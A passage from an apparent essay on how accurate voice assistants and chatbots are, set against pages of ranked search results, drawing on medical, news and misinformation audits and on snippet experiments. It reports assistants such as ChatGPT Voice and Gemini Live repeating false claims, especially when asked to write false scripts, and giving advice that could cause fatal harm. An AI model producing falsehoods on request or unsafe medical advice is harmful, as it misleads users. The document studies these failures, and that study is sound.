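"Understood" is the weakest of these measures, because nobody outside Amazon could see what Alexa had heard. The researchers counted a question as understood if Amazon's separate transcription software got the topic right, or if Alexa repeated the topic in its reply. In a trial using topics read out on their own, that software got 77 per cent right and transcribed "Yeezy" as "Easy". Alexa may have understood some questions that the software mistranscribed. A bigger limitation is that all four phrasings were neutral, so one can infer almost nothing from the 99.4 per cent figure about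 questions such as "Is Obama planning a coup?"

### Medical and emergency questions

A wrong answer does most damage when somebody acts on it, so *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) scored what people decided to do as well as what the assistants said. Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 volunteers used Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Google Home Mini in a laboratory at Northeastern University. Each volunteer read a short scenario, such as having a headache while taking a blood thinner and having asthma and a nut allergy. They had five minutes to question the assistant in their own words and then said what they would do. A physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, on a scale from none to death.

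The volunteers attempted 394 tasks and settled on an action in only 168. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have killed someone. These were 29 and 16 per cent of the completed tasks, or 12 and 7 per cent of all tasks.

In one scenario, a person taking Xanax, a sedative, was thinking of adding melatonin. Google Assistant read out a summary from a website called Xanax-wiki.com. The summary listed Xanax among the drugs "that melatonin always interacts with" and then continued in garbled English about anxiety. The volunteer concluded, "I can take it together." Bickmore and colleagues blamed the assistant alone. That seems a little harsh, since the passage did contain a warning, though a person could easily miss it on one hearing.

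The researchers traced the cause of 44 harmful cases and blamed the assistant in 13, the user in 20 and both in 11. Most often, the volunteer left out part of the scenario, got a correct answer to the incomplete question and acted on it. A results page would not necessarily have helped. Siri usually displayed a list of web pages, which the volunteers could open, yet accounted for 27 of the 49 potentially harmful outcomes.

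The 12 per cent is not an error rate for everyday medical questions. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that several facts mattered at once, which they admitted was beyond the assistants of the time. They also asked for worst-case ratings and had no comparison group using a search engine or common sense.

In August and October 2018, two researchers put 54 questions about vaccines to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on iPads and scored each reply out of six for comprehension, accuracy and the quality of the source. Siri averaged 5.16, Google Assistant 5.10 and Alexa 0.98. Siri and Google Assistant tended to say something like "Here's what I found on the web" and show a link, and the researchers gave full marks for accuracy if the linked page contained the right answer, so the scores mostly don't measure spoken answers. Alexa tried more often to answer aloud, but frequently said "Sorry,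 I don't know that", which earned few points or none. The answers it did speak were factually correct, though often ungrammatical.

*Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression* distinguishes spoken answers from web links more clearly. Of 14 questions, Alexa answered 11 aloud and Siri answered five. Siri ran a web search for eight of the other nine. Alexa gave clinically appropriate advice on four questions and Siri on two, but with so few questions that difference is too small to mean much. Alexa had come last by a wide margin on vaccines, so an assistant's ranking on one health topic doesn't reliably predict its ranking on another.

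*Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction* tested Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on smart speakers only. Siri recognised 83 per cent of the questions, Google Assistant 74 and Alexa 64. The researchers rated answer quality as low in 57 of 105 cases and high in two.

In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight spoken questions about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) for *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (2023). Two emergency physicians rated the 32 responses. Only 19 were related to CPR, and nine suggested calling the emergency services. Eleven gave instructions, but only four gave them aloud, and instructions on a screen may be no use in an emergency to someone whose hands are busy. The researchers also typed the questions into ChatGPT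 3.5, an early chatbot built on a large language model. It gave relevant information for all eight questions and instructions for six.

### Tests of current assistants

None of those scores covers the newer assistants that have replaced, or begun to replace, the old ones. The most relevant test of these is a speech audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and keeps a database of false claims. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims about health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation. They gave each assistant three prompts per claim, 60 in all. For each claim, they asked whether it was true (a neutral prompt), asked how or why it had happened (a leading prompt), and requested a script presenting it as fact (a malicious prompt).

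Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of the 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the results for each type of prompt:

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Request for a false script | 50% | 45% | 0% |

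Most of the failures came from requests for a script. These failures matter to anyone worried about propaganda, but a person who asks for a false radio bulletin and gets one has not been misinformed. The neutral and leading questions are the relevant ones for people who want information. On these 40 prompts, ChatGPT Voice failed three times (7.5 per cent) and Gemini Live five times (12.5 per cent), compared with 22 and 23 per cent in the headline results.

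The samples are small, however, and each 5 per cent in the table is a single answer. If Alexa+ failed on one neutral question in ten, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 of them without a mistake. Its clean record across all 60 prompts is still impressive, particularly since the old Alexa did so badly on leading questions about the 2020 election.

Other recent audits used text. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard used ten claims for that test and 20 for the speech audit, so the lower rates in speech don't show that chatbots are less likely to repeat false claims when they speak.

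By far the largest test was also in text. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose the questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to trick the software. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorial comment wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

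The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The EBU (2025) led its press release with that figure, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated it in July 2026. The figure covers sourcing as well as accuracy, so it is not an ordinary error rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, and included answers that gave no direct source or cited a page that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20 per cent.

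Gemini had the worst overall result of the four assistants, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. But leaving quotations aside, it was the least likely to make significant factual errors. Journalists found them in 14 per cent of its answers, compared with 16 per cent for Perplexity, 18 for Copilot and 20 for ChatGPT.

These results apply only partly to speech. Factual errors are still errors when read aloud, but many of the sourcing faults concern links, which listeners don't get. Each question also began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The models are also now well over a year old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent between its earlier round and this one, so current versions are probably better than the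 2025 figures suggest.

### Counting refusals

Auditors have variously counted refusals as errors, left them out of the score, or counted only false statements against the assistant. An assistant that refused every question would score zero under the first rule, have no score under the second, and look perfect under the third.

In the vaccine test, refusals lowered Alexa's average to less than one point out of six. EBU and BBC left refusals out, which made little difference because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Their companion toolkit for developers, however, lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. NewsGuard changed its rule between audits. Its June 2025 test of 11 chatbots reported a "fail rate" of 40 per cent that combined false claims with non-responses (NewsGuard, 2025). In the 2026 speech audit, Blachez and colleagues counted only false statements as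 failures and put non-responses in a separate category. They write that Alexa+ "declined" every time and often explained why the claim was false. Some of its responses may therefore have been plain refusals, which would have counted as failures in June 2025.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In the medical test, volunteers using Alexa gave up or ran out of time on 125 of 136 tasks, and only two of their actions were potentially harmful. As a share of all tasks, Alexa was the safest of the three assistants and Siri the most dangerous, with potential harm in 21 per cent of tasks compared with 16 per cent for Google Assistant. But volunteers completed 100 tasks with Siri and only 57 with Google Assistant. Among completed tasks, Google Assistant was more dangerous than Siri, with potential harm in 35 per cent compared with 27 per cent.

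The older error rates that Epstein and colleagues collected vary between studies and run as high as 48 per cent for Cortana. Without knowing how each study treated refusals, readers can't tell whether an assistant with a high rate gave more false answers or just said "I don't know" more often.

The fairest solution is to report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because how bad a refusal is depends on the situation. A user who wanted a football result can look it up on their phone, but a refusal delays someone trying to revive a relative.

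### Wording that changes the answer

Most audits use one or two phrasings of each question, and the choice affects the score. In the 2019 news test, Alexa gave relevant answers to 80 per cent of the questions it understood that began "Can you tell me about", but only 62 per cent of those that began "What is new with", on the same topics. Alexa could recite the Wikipedia article on Jeff Sessions, a former attorney general, when asked what had happened to him, but found nothing when asked what was new with him.

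Here the wrong phrasing mostly produced silence or an irrelevant answer, but when the question is about a false claim, it can produce a false answer. Gemini Live's failure rate rose from 5 per cent on neutral questions to 20 per cent on leading ones, although with only 20 claims that is a change from one failure to four. Changing a single word had affected the old Alexa's answers about the 2020 election in the same way. An audit that uses only neutral wording will therefore miss some of the failures that people reported in recordings.

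An assistant may also give different answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A test on a single day would show only that day's answer. Answers may also vary between users' devices. Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues (2023) covered this in *Voice Assistants’ Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* by having smartphone owners ask their own assistants questions such as "Should I get the COVID vaccine?"

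### Rare and severe errors

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions with 95 per cent accuracy, so that it gets 50 wrong, and suppose that 100 of the questions are leading ones. The errors could be spread evenly, or they could all fall on the leading questions:

| | 900 ordinary questions | 100 leading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 45 wrong (5%) | 5 wrong (5%) |
| Errors concentrated | 0 wrong (0%) | 50 wrong (50%) |

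The average is the same in both cases. But the second assistant, whose errors are concentrated, never gives a false answer to an ordinary question and gives one every other time someone asks about a rumour they already half believe. It would score 100 per cent in an audit with only neutral questions and 75 per cent in one where half the questions were leading.

In general, if a share *p* of the questions are leading, the overall error rate is

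$$e = p\,e_L + (1-p)\,e_N$$

where *e_L* is the error rate on leading questions and *e_N* the rate on neutral ones. With Gemini Live's 20 and 5 per cent, the overall rate is 6.5 per cent if one question in ten is leading and 12.5 per cent if half are. The auditors choose *p* when they write their questions. Only the companies are in a position to know what it is in real use.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In a test of 1,000 questions, an assistant would score 95 per cent whether its 50 errors were wrong football scores or suggestions like the penny challenge. Bickmore and colleagues avoided this by rating severity. Other auditors could do the same, but they would still miss very rare errors. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, a random sample the size of the 2019 news test has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Auditors would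 need about 30,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. At that rate, an assistant answering a million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Audits are good at measuring common faults, but the public still depends largely on people who happen to hear the rare ones and complain.

### Comparisons with the results page

None of these audits compared the accuracy of a spoken answer with that of the results page for the same query. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos unintentionally came close when they looked up each topic on Google to check what Alexa had said, but they did not record how well the results page would have served someone with the same question.

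The best recent comparison tested text chatbots rather than voice assistants. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, they put a neutral and a leading question about each story to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a search engine's first page of results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood without question. This rule favoured the search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass even if few readers would have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the results pages, while the AI summaries that some search engines now put above their results failed more often.

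Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. Both objections are partly valid for answers read on a screen, but a listener gets less from the context. In an answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta's chatbot presented a false story as a magazine report and mentioned no doubts until the sixth paragraph. A listener might well have stopped the answer before then.

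NPR's result is evidence against the idea that a single answer must be less accurate than a list. But a chatbot that reads several pages and writes a reply is very different from a speaker that reads out one excerpt. To measure the disadvantage of the older format, auditors would have had to put each question to a smart speaker and a search engine at the same time, and count the cases in which the speaker was wrong and the first page of results held a correction. The coup question was one such case, but these audits did not measure how many others there were.

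## What a page of ranked results gives that one spoken answer does not

Rory Cellan-Jones found a correction to the coup story on a screen, but his Google Home had not given him that correction. A results page shows much else that a speaker leaves out. One way to judge the loss is to work out what each part of the page does for a reader and how much of that a spoken answer can keep.

### What the listener loses

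A results page offers several answers, usually about ten, so a reader who finds the first one thin or odd can try the next. The answers can also cover different readings of the question. Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, gives the example "are the tiger cubs safe?", which could be asking whether the cubs are in danger or whether they are dangerous. A results page can include pages on both, but a voice assistant has to pick one. In the 2019 news test, Alexa picked Popeye the cartoon character over the restaurant chain, which a results page would probably have listed a line or two further down.

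A page of ranked results can also show that people disagree. A reader can notice that two headlines contradict each other without opening either page or knowing which is right. Someone who asks a smart speaker whether reptiles are good pets may hear a snippet from a page in favour of them, with no hint that another page argues the opposite.

Before choosing a result, a reader can typically see its source, its date and a short preview, as Narayanan and De Cremer (2022) note in *“Google Told Me So!” On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*. Lewandowski (2012), in *Credibility in Web Search Engines*, describes two separate judgements, one of the descriptions on the results page and another of the pages people open. A listener makes a single judgement while the answer is still playing. In interviews for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024), one person said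 they usually question results from pages "that are not like a name that I recognize". Hearing an unfamiliar name before the claim could raise the same doubt, so Google's "According to" was useful, although a name such as "rumble.com" does not show what kind of source it is. Google left out the date, which would have helped with the coup answer because the video behind it was from 2014.

The order of the results is a recommendation about where to look first, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe what is there. When a voice assistant replies with one sentence, the recommendation and the decision to believe it merge into one step, and the sentence sounds like the answer.

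A headline can show that an excerpt comes from a fact check, a satire or an opinion column. Alexa read out claims that Full Fact had rejected, and a headline above the same words would probably have warned a reader. The reader could then have opened the whole article, including the verdict, with one click. A listener has to catch the site's name, find a screen and search for the article.

Finally, a reader can return to a results page. They can reread a sentence to check whether it contained a "not", or find the page again the next day in the browser's history. Alexa's app logs requests and replies, but that helps only people who know the log exists.

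Makers of voice assistants had two partial remedies, which were to name the source aloud and to send a link to the user's phone. Neither restores everything:

| What a results page supplies | Does spoken attribution restore it? | Does a link to the source restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answers | No | No |
| Visible disagreement | No | Only if the source mentions it |
| Source's name before the claim | Yes, if spoken first | No, the listener sees it afterwards |
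| Source's date and kind | Rarely | Usually, but afterwards |
| Recommendation without assertion | Partly | No |
| Headline and context | No | Yes |
| Route to the full page | Only through a new search | Yes |
| Record to return to | No | Yes, of the source |

A link that opened the full list of results would restore much more, but only for people who picked up the phone.

The gap in the top two rows matters because a link to an answer's own source encourages weaker checking. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults look into questions such as whether a friend should buy an expensive detox kit. Each person used both Google and Bing-Chat, a chatbot that wrote answers with links to its sources. With Google, all 30 consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones, such as the Ministry of Health, even when these weren't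 the first results. With Bing-Chat, half clicked on the links it supplied, mostly to see whether the summary matched them, which is less useful than checking whether independent sources agree.

The participants knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual, and they used the summer 2023 version of Bing Chat. But the distinction applies to a link on a phone. Such a link would have exposed Alexa's misuse of Full Fact, because the article contradicted the answer. It would have helped someone asking about the coup much less, because the website did contain that claim.

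### The dilemma of the direct answer

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) traces how search engines moved towards single answers. Early search engines compiled lists of sources that matched a query. Later ones could recommend a single source and then extract an answer from it, which made them a kind of "oracle machinery".

Users face a dilemma between convenience and diligence. A direct answer saves them the work of opening and comparing pages, but that work is also how they catch mistakes. At a screen, they can choose for each question, accepting the answer box for a football score and reading on for a drug interaction. Someone who asks a smart speaker has mostly chosen convenience before hearing the answer, and may not realise it. Potthast presented this dilemma at a November 2019 seminar, whose proceedings were published as Anand, Cavedon and colleagues'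 *Conversational Search* (2020). His summary there notes that voice-only systems usually don't even indicate that other answers exist.

Developers also have a reason to choose direct answers, because users seem to like them. A company that made people compare sources would risk losing users to one that didn't.

Potthast, Hagen and Stein proposed a disclaimer that the answer is not necessarily true and merely fits the question well. This describes the software accurately, but because the disclaimer applies equally to every answer, it would not have helped anyone tell Alexa's correct reply about who won the 2020 election from its false reply that the election was stolen. It would also lengthen every answer by a few seconds, and people who heard it twenty times a day would probably stop noticing it. Telling listeners when other pages disagree would be more informative, but the software would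 first have to detect the disagreement.

*Browsing with Alexa* (Natale and Cooke, 2020), a media studies paper, treats voice assistants as interfaces to the web, like browsers and search engines. All such interfaces narrow the web down to something a person can use. There were more than 1.7 billion websites at the time, so reducing them to a page of ten results is a far bigger cut than reducing ten results to one. But the reader of a results page chooses which of the ten to use, a choice the user of a speaker doesn't get to make.

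Natale and Cooke compare how Google's search engine and Google Assistant respond to the same keyword. The search engine points to many sources, whereas the assistant often gives a single result, in many cases from Wikipedia. They see this as a design choice but also as a property of the medium, because reading several answers aloud takes too long. They are more troubled that users can't see this narrowing. Google advertised its assistant as "Your own personal Google", and people address it by the company's name, so an answer that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote can sound like Google's own knowledge.

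Natale and Cooke argue this but did not test what users believe. Some listeners surely know that the assistant is reading from a website, especially when it names one. Natale and Cooke also mention that people with visual impairments may find a voice interface easier to use, and that handing searches to software can be attractive because most people are not especially good at them.

### Recommending a page and asserting a claim

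Philosophers call it "testimony" when people come to believe something because somebody told them. They disagree about whether a search engine can give testimony, and their reasons help explain what changes when it answers aloud.

Munton imagines a friend asking how to make a grilled cheese sandwich and getting a list of recipe books in reply. The list answers a different question, "Where can I find information about how to make a grilled cheese sandwich?" Munton argues that a results page does the same. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2012), a commentary on the philosopher Thomas Simpson's work, similarly concludes that a search engine can testify only that someone "is considered a good informant".

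A list of search results should contain pages that help with the question, while a direct answer has to be true. Google applied the standard for a list when it described the coup snippet as an algorithmic match to the query. That description was accurate, but it didn't excuse a false reply to a yes-or-no question.

Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, rejects the comparison between search results and testimony, partly because people who testify don't normally hand over a ranked list. He compares a search engine to a library's classification system. A shelf marked "Britain" that holds only books about England distorts the subject even if every book on it is accurate. This comparison fits a results page well but a smart speaker badly, because a librarian who responds to a question by reading out one paragraph from one book is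 answering the question rather than classifying books. So even someone who denies that results pages give testimony has reason to treat the spoken answer differently.

Narayanan and De Cremer see less of a difference, because of how people use ranked results. Suppose Betty asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real, and he hands her a pile of articles with the best on top. He has asserted nothing about the climate, but Betty trusts him, reads only the top few and believes them. People who say "Google told me" treat a search engine the same way. Narayanan and De Cremer call this "bent testimony", a term the philosopher Regina Rini coined for sharing on social media, where nobody has settled whether passing on a story means endorsing it. They describe Google's snippets and similar boxes as "as close as it gets to a direct assertion from Google".

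They also use an analogy to show how the two formats differ in degree. A friend hands over a box and says there is a beetle inside. The friend's word hardly matters if the box is transparent, but it is the only evidence if the box is opaque. They liken a results page to a translucent box, where one can see something small and dark but has to trust the friend that it's a beetle. A spoken answer is much closer to the opaque box, because the listener has only the claim, perhaps the name of a website, and whatever they already knew.

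It is harder to say whether the smart speaker itself asserts anything. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion: a system's outputs must have the function of describing something, and the people who deal with the system must be able to impose sanctions on it. An Echo's answer about the 2020 election plainly describes something, but scolding the device has no effect. On this account, better candidates for making the assertion are the website's author, who wrote the words, and the company, which chose to play them. The words "According to" attribute the claim to the author. Even so, when a person answers a question with "According to the *Post*, yes", the listener reasonably assumes that the person thinks the *Post* is worth quoting.

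Freiman (2024) avoids the dispute by proposing a separate category, "AI-testimony", for propositions that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seem to the hearer similar to a human's. The category fits newer assistants, which write their own replies, better than older ones, which read out sentences a person had written.

German law has long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly liable for what they find. Vetrugno reports in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview, a machine-written summary shown with its search results. The summary had said that a publishing house ran subscription scams, and the court granted the publisher an interim injunction. The ruling leaves open how the law would treat an excerpt that a voice assistant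 reads out word for word, because this falls somewhere between a list of links and a newly written summary.

### The chance of meeting a contradiction

Suppose the first answer is wrong. A list protects the reader only if one of the other results contradicts it and the reader looks at that result. Let *e_i* be the probability that the reader examines result *i*, and *c_i* the probability that this result contradicts the wrong answer. If all these events are independent, the reader fails to meet a contradiction at result *i* with probability 1 − *e_i c_i*. Multiplying these terms gives the chance of missing every contradiction, so the chance of meeting at least one is

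$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - e_i c_i)$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements. They assume three further results, each with a 50 per cent chance of contradicting the wrong answer:

| | Chance of examining each of the three results | Chance of meeting a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 60%, 40%, 20% | about 50% |
| Hurried reader | 20%, 10%, 5% | about 17% |
| Listener | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

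The careful reader's chance of meeting a contradiction is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.496. For the listener every *e_i* is zero, so the chance is zero however many good pages the search engine found. If an assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, careful readers would meet a contradiction for about 25 of them, hurried readers for about eight and listeners for none. A listener might still doubt an answer that sounds absurd or conflicts with something they know, but so might a reader.

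Assuming independence overstates the advantage of the results page. Narayanan and De Cremer point out that the top few links often resemble one another, so if one repeats a falsehood, the others may well do the same. People who examine the third result have also usually examined the second. In the extreme case, the three results either all contradict the wrong answer or all fail to, and readers who examine a less popular result have always examined the more popular ones too. The careful reader's chance of seeing a contradiction then falls to 30 per cent (a 60 per cent chance of examining any result, multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that the results contradict the answer), and the hurried reader's falls to 10 per cent.

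The model also leaves out what happens when the first answer is right. Suppose each of the three results has a 10 per cent chance of contradicting a correct answer. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, careful readers would see a false contradiction of those answers about 110 times. They would see a useful contradiction of a wrong answer 25 times. To benefit from disagreement, readers therefore have to judge which source deserves more trust, and for that they need the names, dates and headlines that speech also leaves out.

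### Answering or declining

A speaker with one doubtful passage can read it out or decline to answer. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one (this *c* is not the probability in the previous model), and count declining as zero. If the probability that the passage is right is *p*, the expected value of reading it out is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is above zero only if

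$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a wrong football score does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident. If a wrong answer about mixing cleaning products does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent confident. An assistant with a single threshold for all questions would therefore answer too few questions about football or too many about cleaning products.

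Declining to answer can do harm, as when someone asks how to revive a relative. If the harm from declining is *d*, the confidence threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(*b* + *c*). With a benefit of 1 from a right answer and a harm of 3 from a wrong one, the assistant should require 75 per cent confidence if declining does no harm, but only 50 per cent if *d* is 1.

The decision is easier for a search engine with a screen, because it can still show the list of results when it isn't confident enough to put a passage in a box. When it does show the box, the list limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 10 points when read aloud, but only 5 on a screen, because half the readers notice a contradiction in time. The confidence threshold is then 91 per cent for speech and 83 per cent for the screen, so a passage with 87 per cent confidence should go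 in the box but should not be read aloud. Google may sometimes have applied a stricter rule to speech, as when Google Home stopped calling Donald Trump crazy while the typed search still brought up the same text. However, the company has not published its thresholds, and the coup answer passed both the one for speech and the one for the screen.

All of this arithmetic needs the probability that a passage is true, and a score for relevance is a poor substitute.

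Van der Sluis (2026) argues in *From Validity to Inter-Subjectivity* that search companies should pay attention to the reliability of information instead of trying to verify claims, because verification often takes expertise and investigation that neither they nor their users can readily supply. A results page suits this approach because it can show signs of reliability beside each result and let readers judge the claims themselves. A voice assistant that gives one answer or none has to make some of that judgment for the listener, even if its makers never intended it to. It could read out two answers or ask what the user meant, but either would take more of the listener's time.

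### How far readers look

Much of this argument depends on people using the results page, but few look far below the top. The order of the results can also mislead them. Experiments covered in Communications of the ACM suggest that a search company could sway close elections by adjusting that order. Someone who would have read only the first result loses very little when a speaker reads it aloud.

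Reading more results can even lead to worse decisions. According to *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), a simulated "diligent" user would make poorer decisions on yes-or-no health questions than a "lazy" one. The lazy user accepts the first result that gives an answer, while the diligent user continues until three results have given one and then goes with the majority.

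Going by the majority of the top three results can be less accurate than trusting the top one. If the top answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the next two are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 74 per cent of the time, because the two weaker results are sometimes both wrong when the top one is right. The study also found that many results gave no clear answer, so a 50 per cent chance of contradiction is probably too high for many questions.

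This is strong evidence against the idea that more answers are always better, and for ordinary questions with a good first result, a single spoken answer may serve people just as well as a list. But the simulation's diligent user oddly counts a hospital's answer and a supplement shop's answer equally. The people in Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' study more sensibly went past the first results to reach the Ministry of Health. A results page lets people choose a source this way, though they may not do so.

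The objection also concerns average behavior, but people need to check some answers more than others. Someone who never looks past the first result for football scores may well do so before mixing medicines. The loss is therefore greatest for questions where a mistake would be serious, or where the first answer sounds strange enough to check. Checking takes a glance on a screen, while someone using a speaker has to think of another question or go and find a screen.

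If a careful reader reports a bad snippet and Google removes it, that also protects the readers and listeners who would have believed it. Listeners are less likely to report a bad snippet themselves, because they hear no competing result that would show them it is wrong.

The difference between recommending and asserting is smaller if people already treat the top result as Google's word, because a voice assistant then only makes explicit what they were doing anyway. Narayanan and De Cremer advise such people to trust the ranking less, look further down the results, pay more attention to sources and try a second search engine. A reader can do all of this in about a minute. A listener can distrust the answer and ask a different assistant, but can't look further down a list that was never read out.

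## Experiments on how a single answer changes opinions

Researchers have placed a featured snippet above a list of search results that includes opposing views, to see how much the other results protect people from a wrong answer. The main evidence on spoken answers comes from one American research group, which built a simulated Alexa and measured how its replies changed people's choice between two politicians they knew almost nothing about.

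### Snippets above a balanced list

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (2022), Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler asked 96 people in the UK four medical questions, including whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction helps with low back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical evidence on a treatment. Participants answered each question, looked at a results page and answered again. One of the four pages had ten ordinary results. The other three had a snippet above nine ordinary results. The snippet was correct on one page, incorrect on another and the opposite of the participant's first answer on the third. The researchers balanced the results between those that supported the right answer and those that supported the wrong one.

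| Results page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% |

The incorrect snippet roughly halved the number of people with the right answer, from 60 to 31. The effect size, Cohen's *g*, measures how lopsided the switches were, from 0 if equal numbers switched each way to 0.5 if everyone who switched went the same way. It was 0.39 for the incorrect snippet, which works out as 33 people switching from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. It was 0.21 for the correct snippet, or 24 people switching from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong.

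After seeing a snippet that contradicted their answer, 52 of the 96 participants changed it, compared with 24 after seeing ordinary results alone. Participants who had been right saw a false snippet, and those who had been wrong saw a true one, so the changes largely cancelled out in the last row of the table.

The paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of these results. McNemar's test can't give a value larger than the number of people who changed their minds, but the paper reports 225.73 for the incorrect snippet. This is exactly what the test would give if each person were counted ten times, once for every result on the page. Counting each person once gives about 21, which is still far beyond chance. The correct snippet's effect then becomes only just significant, and the small changes in the other two rows are no longer significant.

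Participants also became more confident, whether or not the snippet was true. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence rose from 3.36 to 4.89 after an incorrect snippet and from 3.54 to the same 4.89 after a correct one. They rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones. That result may not generalise, because the researchers used only one correct and one incorrect snippet per question, and a few persuasive false passages could have produced it.

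Participants could not open any of the results, which probably made the snippet more influential than in an ordinary search. But they had to rate the credibility of every result on the page, so they must have paid more attention to the list than most people do. Even so, more than half of those who started with the right answer gave it up after seeing an incorrect snippet. Calculations of how likely a reader is to see a contradiction therefore give an upper limit on how much a list protects people, since many who see it will believe the snippet anyway.

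Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, let people open the results. They chose questions with no right answer, such as whether children should have to wear school uniforms and whether obesity is a disease, and recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views. Each person saw a snippet that argued for one side, above nine results that alternated between the sides. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

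On a seven-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favour became 0.55 points more favourable on average, and people who saw one against became 0.28 points less favourable. The gap between the two groups was 0.7 standard deviations (*d* = 0.70), a fairly large effect for a few lines of text. When a snippet opposed a person's existing mild view, however, the person switched to the snippet's side in only 14 per cent of cases.

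Some participants also adopted the kind of argument the snippet made, such as a moral or an economic one. Of 99 people who had not used that kind beforehand, 32 used it afterwards. The researchers compared this 32 per cent with the 14 per cent expected if people chose among seven kinds at random. This is weaker evidence than the change in attitudes, because some kinds of argument come to mind more readily than others and people could also have found the same kind further down the page.

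Fewer than one in five participants opened any result, and half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Every results page in the experiment had a snippet, so Bink and colleagues could not separate the effect of the snippet box from the effect of being first. The distinction hardly matters for smart speaker users, who hear only the first result.

### A simulated Alexa

Epstein and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,736 American participants. The first two used a simulated Google, and the third, with 1,138 people, used a simulated Alexa called Dyslexa. To get undecided voters, the researchers used candidates for prime minister of Australia. In the Alexa experiment, these were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who stood in 2019. Participants rated their familiarity with both men at barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

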